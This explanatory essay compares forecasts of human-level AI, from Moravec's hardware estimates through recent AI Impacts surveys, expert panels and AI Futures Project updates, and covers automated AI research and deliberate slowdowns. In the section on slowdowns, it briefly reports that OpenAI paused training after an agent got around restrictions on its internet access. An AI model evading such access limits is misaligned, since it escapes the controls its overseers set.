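Moravec says his date for the supercomputer assumed an effort like that of the weapons laboratories. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second, but robotics researchers did not have access to them. The V100 chip, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, beat his mid-1980s target tenfold, if we ignore the cost of the rest of the computer and the chip's less precise arithmetic. If price-performance has improved by 49% a year since then, $1,000 now buys about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

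Kurzweil missed his hardware target by a factor of several hundred. The B200 of 2024 does a tenth of the calculations he expected and costs tens of thousands of dollars. But he estimated that the brain does 200 times as much computing as Moravec did. With Moravec's figure, he would have been nearly right about the date, so most of the error came from not knowing how much computing the brain does.

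The successful prediction about abilities concerned a single game with fixed rules. Moravec had expected that by 2010 a robot would be able to vacuum, dust the shelves and take out the rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by then, but no robot could do all three jobs. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) gives very little weight to dates that come from hardware trends. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. He quotes the example of the honeybee. Computers had probably matched the power of its brain for years, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could look after itself outdoors.

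### How far to trust a date

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* analyses 65 public predictions of human-level AI. Where they could, the researchers converted each prediction into the year by which the predictor thought human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. The median year was 2037 for all predictions and 2024 for those made before 2000. About half of those earlier dates have therefore passed without general agreement that human-level AI exists.

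The earliest predictions were the most optimistic. All six from before 1980 put the machine less than 30 years away, below the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. Later forecasters were more cautious, and those who wrote before 2000 put the machine about as many years away as those who wrote after. The correlation between forecasters' ages and their predicted waits was almost zero, so they did not tend to choose dates within their own lifetimes, contrary to what critics sometimes suggest.

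Forecast dates depend partly on who gives them and whether they come from surveys or public statements. Since 2000, researchers who work specifically on human-level AI have given a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. People who expect a technology soon are more likely to choose a career in it. Public statements also tend to give dates about ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because surprising views are more likely to be published. For example, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) claims in its headline that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, which is a poor guide to what a typical researcher expects.

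A median can also hide wide disagreement. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report their 2012 and 2013 survey about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Muehlhauser reports that, among the highly cited AI scientists who answered, the median date for an even chance of such a machine was 2050, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

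Muehlhauser noticed that the median forecast seemed to move about one year later each year. He suspected that people with no real idea choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because a nearer date seems reckless and a later one seems overconfident.

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers no longer fit that pattern. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of four rounds. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

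Some recent forecasts have already proved too slow. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so a model had nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast almost eight months early. The question was about software tasks, however, and someone can underestimate progress there while overestimating it in robotics.

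### Dates given now

The 2042 figure comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10% of invited researchers replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates, but it was asked a different question. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.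 If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047.

The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 under that assumption is 50%, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts gave a 75% chance by 2065 under the same assumption, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% in the late 2050s.

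The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The table includes Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public.

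| Forecast | When people answered | What has to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 |
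| Metaculus | by July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | about the end of 2027 |

In less than two years the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier again. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had a median date of 2028 for an intelligence explosion. By the end of that year he did not expect full automation of coding, an earlier milestone, until late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought this forward to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. Three months later they moved them sharply. The latest date could easily change again, though it is reasonable to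 change a forecast when new evidence arrives.

Others who follow the same evidence are less sure. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance.

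### How much comes from the wording

The largest gap between AI Impacts' dates is within its own survey, in which researchers gave 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that could take over every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a difference of 56 years is hard to justify. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and how it asked the questions may be part of the reason. Changing the question moved the date by more than the 23 years between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the expert panel's 2050.

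The "every task" question comes closest of these to the performance standard for a brain-equivalent computer. In an earlier round, AI Impacts (2022) asked people to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. To qualify, though, a machine must do every task better and more cheaply than people, so a computer that only matched them, at great expense, could arrive earlier.

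White-collar work is a much lower standard. An AI could do all of it and still be unable to do physical tasks such as changing a baby's nappy. Two questions on Metaculus differ in the same way. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second requires, among other things, that the system can control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

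The expert panel's definition of AGI requires no physical skill, yet the panel expects AGI later than the other group expects machines that can do every task. So besides using different definitions, the two groups must disagree about the pace of progress or about how strictly to read the question.

Including consciousness in the question can move the forecast date by a century or more. In 2017 IEEE Spectrum asked several experts when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil said 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to ask about machines "as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and said they were well over 100 years away. Hanson predicted about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they did not.

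AI researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, while 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

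### Forecasts that include automated research

AI Impacts' "every task" question does not mention machines that speed up research. Some respondents may have taken them into account and others may not have, so the 2042 date cannot show how much difference self-programming makes.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does account for AI speeding up research. It forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model did. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The assumed speed-up can therefore move a forecast by years, even for a milestone only a few years away.

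The project changed its view in November 2026 mainly because of a new METR report. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, with access that outsiders rarely get. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, at a guess about 80%. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

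This also differs from the fairly steady rise in Epoch AI's public index. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the figures include models Anthropic has not released. The evidence still covers only one company, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

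Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this into a date. One method extends the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and assumes no further speed-up from automation. It gives July or September 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Their full model, which includes further automation, gives February 2027 when they fit it to the 1.7-fold speed-up.

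Further automation therefore seems to save five to seven months at most. The comparison is not exact, because the full model usually also starts from a higher level of research taste. When Lifland and colleagues required it to match a smaller speed-up in May as well, its date moved later. The simple method also includes the acceleration AI has already caused. A small saving is to be expected for a goal so close, since repeated doublings of pace save much more time on a 40-year job than on a short one.

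Other forecasts concern the speed-up itself. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If its growth rate tripled, it would grow as much in one year as it previously did in three. METR's later estimate for Anthropic uses a different measure and falls short of tripling, but it makes 8% look low. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a chance of about 60% that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

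In the Cybernews poll, about 48% of researchers said that AI able to speed up its own development, with little human involvement, already existed or would exist within two years, and 47% said the same of AGI. As a group, they did not expect self-improvement to come much before AGI, which would leave it little time to speed up AGI's arrival. But the sample was small, and the terms were so loose that respondents may have been thinking of very different systems.

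### If developers slow down on purpose

Most of these dates assume that nobody deliberately holds AI back for long. In 2022 AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI contains no such condition, so its panel may have allowed for a slowdown, which could partly explain why its dates are later.

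AI companies have already slowed some of their training. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. When Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40% of respondents wanted a slowdown.

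The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay is far longer than the five to seven months that further automation saves in the project's November forecast.

A pause of a few months would hardly affect a forecast of 2042, but it could push one of late 2027 into 2028. It would also make the near-term forecasts harder to judge. If developers slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, Lifland and colleagues could fairly say that their forecast assumed no slowdown, and nobody would know whether the date would otherwise have been right.
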